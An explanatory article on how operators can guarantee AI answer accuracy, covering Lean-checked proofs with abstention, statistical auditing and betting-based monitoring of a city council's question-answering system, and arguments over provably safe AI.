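For questions that can be stated formally, an operator can guarantee that no answer is wrong, whatever people ask, by having a program check a proof of each answer. For most other questions, people have to grade a sample of answers, and the guarantee covers the error rate on questions like those in the sample.

### Answering only with a checked proof

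Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a program that checks every step. A system can use Lean to decide when to abstain. The system translates a yes-or-no question into a formal statement and has a model look for a proof of the statement or of its negation. It answers "Yes" if Lean accepts a proof of the statement, "No" if Lean accepts a proof of the negation, and "I don't know" otherwise.

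The model can be very unreliable without causing an error, because a flawed proof fails the check and the system abstains, so a worse model only leaves more questions unanswered.

A checked proof guarantees the formal statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions used, as Lee points out in *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026). The guarantee also depends on the checker working correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a proof of something false. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

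OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of proofs on 6 October 2026, many with Lean versions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, 42% with a complete Lean proof. If OpenAI had published only results with a complete Lean proof, its answer rate would have been about 156 in 4,000, or 4%. This rule would also have kept out three papers that OpenAI later retracted over a sign error, because none of them, Xena notes, had come with Lean code.

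OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced further results, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many claims about which computing problems are hard had relied on this hypothesis. The refutation came with a Lean proof, so people can accept it without trusting the model or finding the result plausible.

Formal proofs are also getting easier to produce, which should reduce the number of abstentions. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how a mathematician and his collaborators formalized his 145-page paper in about 36 hours. Six months earlier, he had not expected to be formalizing his own articles by the end of the year.

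### When the formal statement means something else

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the user meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. If a user asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true and the system translated the question this way, it would find a valid proof of the negation and wrongly answer No.

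An expert would notice this mistake at once, but some statements are much harder to read. Xena reports that a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that its author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. A formal proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

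The written explanation may be wrong even if the formal statement is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this proof in Lean, it returned a correct proof instead. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, where one written lemma is stronger than its Lean version. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but not that it validates the written argument. A system that answers only with a checked proof therefore guarantees its Yes or No, but not the accompanying explanation.

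Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. But a system can ask what the user means. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a program that stops and consults a paper's author whenever a statement has more than one reading.

Without such help, a system sometimes mistranslates. Zhang (2026), in *Sage*, reports a method that produced a faithful formal statement within four attempts for 87% of 175 olympiad problems. If a system answers questions in ordinary language, its error rate can be as high as its mistranslation rate. The operator can estimate that rate only by having people check a sample of translations.

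### A worked example: auditing a question-answering service

Most questions have no formal statement. Suppose a city council runs a system that answers residents' questions about parking, waste and permits. The system receives 40,000 questions in English in September 2026, and the council wants at most 5% of the answers the system gives to be wrong.

The council draws 2,000 of these questions at random and runs the system on them with its final settings. Two officers mark every answer against the regulations without seeing the confidence scores. Before the marking begins, the council chooses five possible thresholds. For 95% confidence overall, it allows each threshold a 1% chance of a false bound, as the theorem in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* requires. The last column gives the exact binomial bound for each threshold.

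| Confidence threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed selective error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.80 | 1,220 | 36 | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.70 | 1,420 | 62 | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.60 | 1,600 | 104 | 6.5% | 8.1% |

The council chooses 0.80, the threshold with the highest answer rate among those whose bound is below 5%. At 0.70, the observed error rate is also below 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be above it. With 95% confidence, all five bounds hold at once, so the council can publish the figure of 4.3% instead of only its 5% target:

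> "We tested version 4.2 of our system on 2,000 questions drawn at random from those that residents sent in English in September 2026. At the confidence threshold now in use, it answered 61% of them. We are 95% confident that, if we had run it on every such question that month, at most 4.3% of the answers it gave would have been wrong, as judged by two council officers against the regulations then in force."

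Because the calibration questions were drawn at random, the council doesn't need the usual assumption that they resemble the others. But the sentence covers only September. To apply it to October, the council would have to assume that residents' questions and the correct answers stay similar.

Alternatively, the council can audit October separately. Suppose it samples 1,000 of the answers the system gave that month and finds 29 wrong. Because the threshold was already fixed, the council doesn't need to correct for choosing among five thresholds. It can say with 95% confidence that at most 3.9% of October's answers were wrong.

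The council cannot tell a resident that her answer is at least 95.7% likely to be right, because the errors could be concentrated in questions like hers. The officers can also make mistakes. If they miss one wrong answer in ten, the September bound rises from 4.3% to 4.8%.

### How many audits do rare errors need?

A 4.3% limit may be acceptable for wrong collection days, but not for advice to put a gas canister in the household waste. Suppose that the officers look for such dangerous answers and find none among n answers. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

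> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 3,000 audited answers, this is about 0.1%. So even a perfect result leaves open the possibility of one dangerous answer in every thousand.

| Limit to establish, at 95% confidence | Answers needed if none is dangerous | Answers needed if one is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 |
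| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 4.7 million |

At five minutes each, marking three million answers would take one person about 125 working years. The council's system gives about 24,400 answers a month, so it would take ten years to produce that many, and the council would surely have replaced the model by then.

The system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of dangerous answers is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of giving none in three million answers. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about one in 28 million.

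The operator can audit fewer answers by making more assumptions. Suppose that only answers to questions about hazardous waste can be dangerous, and that these make up 1% of all answers. Keeping dangerous answers below one in a million overall then means keeping them below one in 10,000 within that group, which takes about 30,000 audits to verify. But the council would need some other reason to be sure that the remaining 99% of answers are harmless.

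The council could also have a second program screen three million answers and send suspicious ones to the officers. If the program catches at least half of all dangerous answers and the officers confirm none, the limit is two in a million. The council could estimate the program's detection rate by planting dangerous answers, if real ones are no harder to detect than planted ones.

### Monitoring that allows repeated checks

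After September, the council has to notice if the system gets worse. Suppose the council marks 100 randomly chosen answers each week and applies a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%.

A test based on betting avoids this problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that more than 5% of the system's answers are wrong. Her money doubles each time the officers find a wrong answer and shrinks to 18/19 of its current amount each time they find a right one. If exactly 5% of the answers are wrong, the game is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1. If fewer are wrong, she loses money on average.

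The council raises an alarm if the gambler ever reaches $20. By an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that she ever does is at most 1 in 20 as long as the error rate stays at or below 5%. This is because if 1,000 such gamblers each stopped on reaching $20, and more than 50 of them got there on average, together they would hold more on average than the $1,000 they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. The argument doesn't depend on when anyone looks, so the council can check after every marked answer.

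If the error rate jumps to 10% when the bet begins, the alarm takes between 145 and 179 marked answers on average, which is less than two weeks. But a long period with few errors delays later alarms. After 1,000 marked answers with 3% errors, the gambler has almost nothing left, and she would need about 1,700 more marked answers at a 10% error rate to reach $20.

The council can therefore start a new $1 bet each month and raise the alarm when any bet reaches $240. The chance of a false alarm over 12 months is then at most 12/240, or 5%. Detecting a jump to 10% at the start of a bet takes an average of 265 to 299 marked answers, or about three weeks.

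The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the error rate is below 5%. This gambler gains in the long run only if the rate is above about 7.2%, so a rise to 6% would probably go unnoticed. A bet with smaller stakes could detect it, but more slowly. This kind of monitoring needs the correct answer only for questions where the officers mark the system's answer, whereas the method of Gibbs and Candès needs it for every question.

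The council should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. It should stop applying the September figure to current answers and pass the affected questions to staff. Raising the threshold may not help, because the new errors could be the system's most confident answers. The officers can then look for a cause among the errors they found, such as a new parking rule or a changed setting. Once the council has fixed the cause, it needs to set a new threshold, label new questions and publish a new statement.

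### What the published statement must specify

A claim such as "95% accurate" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. The table lists the details the council should publish with its sentence.

| Detail | The council's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Questions residents sent in English | Other users may ask harder questions |
| Period | September 2026 | Questions and regulations change |
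| Meaning of "wrong" | Contradicts a regulation, or omits a condition that changes the answer | A looser definition gives a lower error rate |
| Judges | Two officers who did not see the confidence scores | The bound covers only errors that the judges recognize |
| Model and settings | Version 4.2, with its instructions, temperature, quantization and threshold | Any of these can change the answers or the scores |
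| Confidence level | 95%, for all five thresholds together | The sample may have been lucky |
| Conditions that void it | A new model, setting or regulation, a new group of users, or an alarm | The old sample may no longer be representative |

The statement should also give the answer rate, as the council's does.

Operators might easily overlook the settings. If these can vary and the system has no access to the current ones, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating at each permitted setting and always using the most cautious threshold. This protects prediction sets at every setting. The same reasoning works for a joint error limit, but not automatically for a selective one, because a more cautious threshold can raise the selective error rate.

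### Could AI systems come with stronger guarantees?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers can aim for much stronger guarantees than testing provides, including for systems that act in the physical world. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

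For a warehouse robot, the world model might include the robot's braking distance and a person's top walking speed. The specification might require the robot to stop before it touches anyone. A proof would cover every situation the model allows, including ones no tester thought of. The part of this plan that depends on finding and checking proofs has become more realistic since 2024, as the Lean results show.

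The main objection is that the physical world is hard to specify. A proof about the robot doesn't cover wet floors or people running if the world model leaves them out. A chatbot that gives medical advice is even harder, because the specification would have to define harm and the world model would have to predict what readers do with the advice. The Fermat's Last Theorem example has the same gap, but mathematicians can at least agree on what the theorem means.

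Defenders can reply that a world model need not be exact if its errors overstate the danger. The robot's designers can assume the slipperiest floor and the fastest runner, though the robot will then stop more often. They can also add sensors that halt it when conditions fall outside the model. This is a good answer for machines with a few measurable hazards, but nobody knows how to state a similar worst case for the effects of advice on people.

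*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) raises a more recent objection from computability theory. It uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every other program whether its behavior is safe, unless all programs are safe or none are. Some researchers had replied that real computers are finite, so a verifier could check every case. Gumbau Mezquita answers that this works for one fixed finite system, although it often requires an impractical amount of computation, but that no single method can certify safety across all possible finite systems.

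This rules out a verifier that gives the right verdict on every program, but developers don't need one. A verifier can approve a program when it finds a proof of safety and otherwise report that it found none. It will fail to approve some safe programs, just as a system that never errs leaves some questions unanswered. Developers can redesign those programs to make them easier to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a certified system will still be safe after it modifies itself. But an operator could block any modification that lacks a new proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality, which is fair, since a system that must wait for proofs will miss some useful changes.

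The council could use both kinds of assurance. Engineers could prove that its software never releases an answer whose confidence score is below the threshold, because that requirement is easy to state formally. The council would still need the officers' audit to check whether answers about parking are right.
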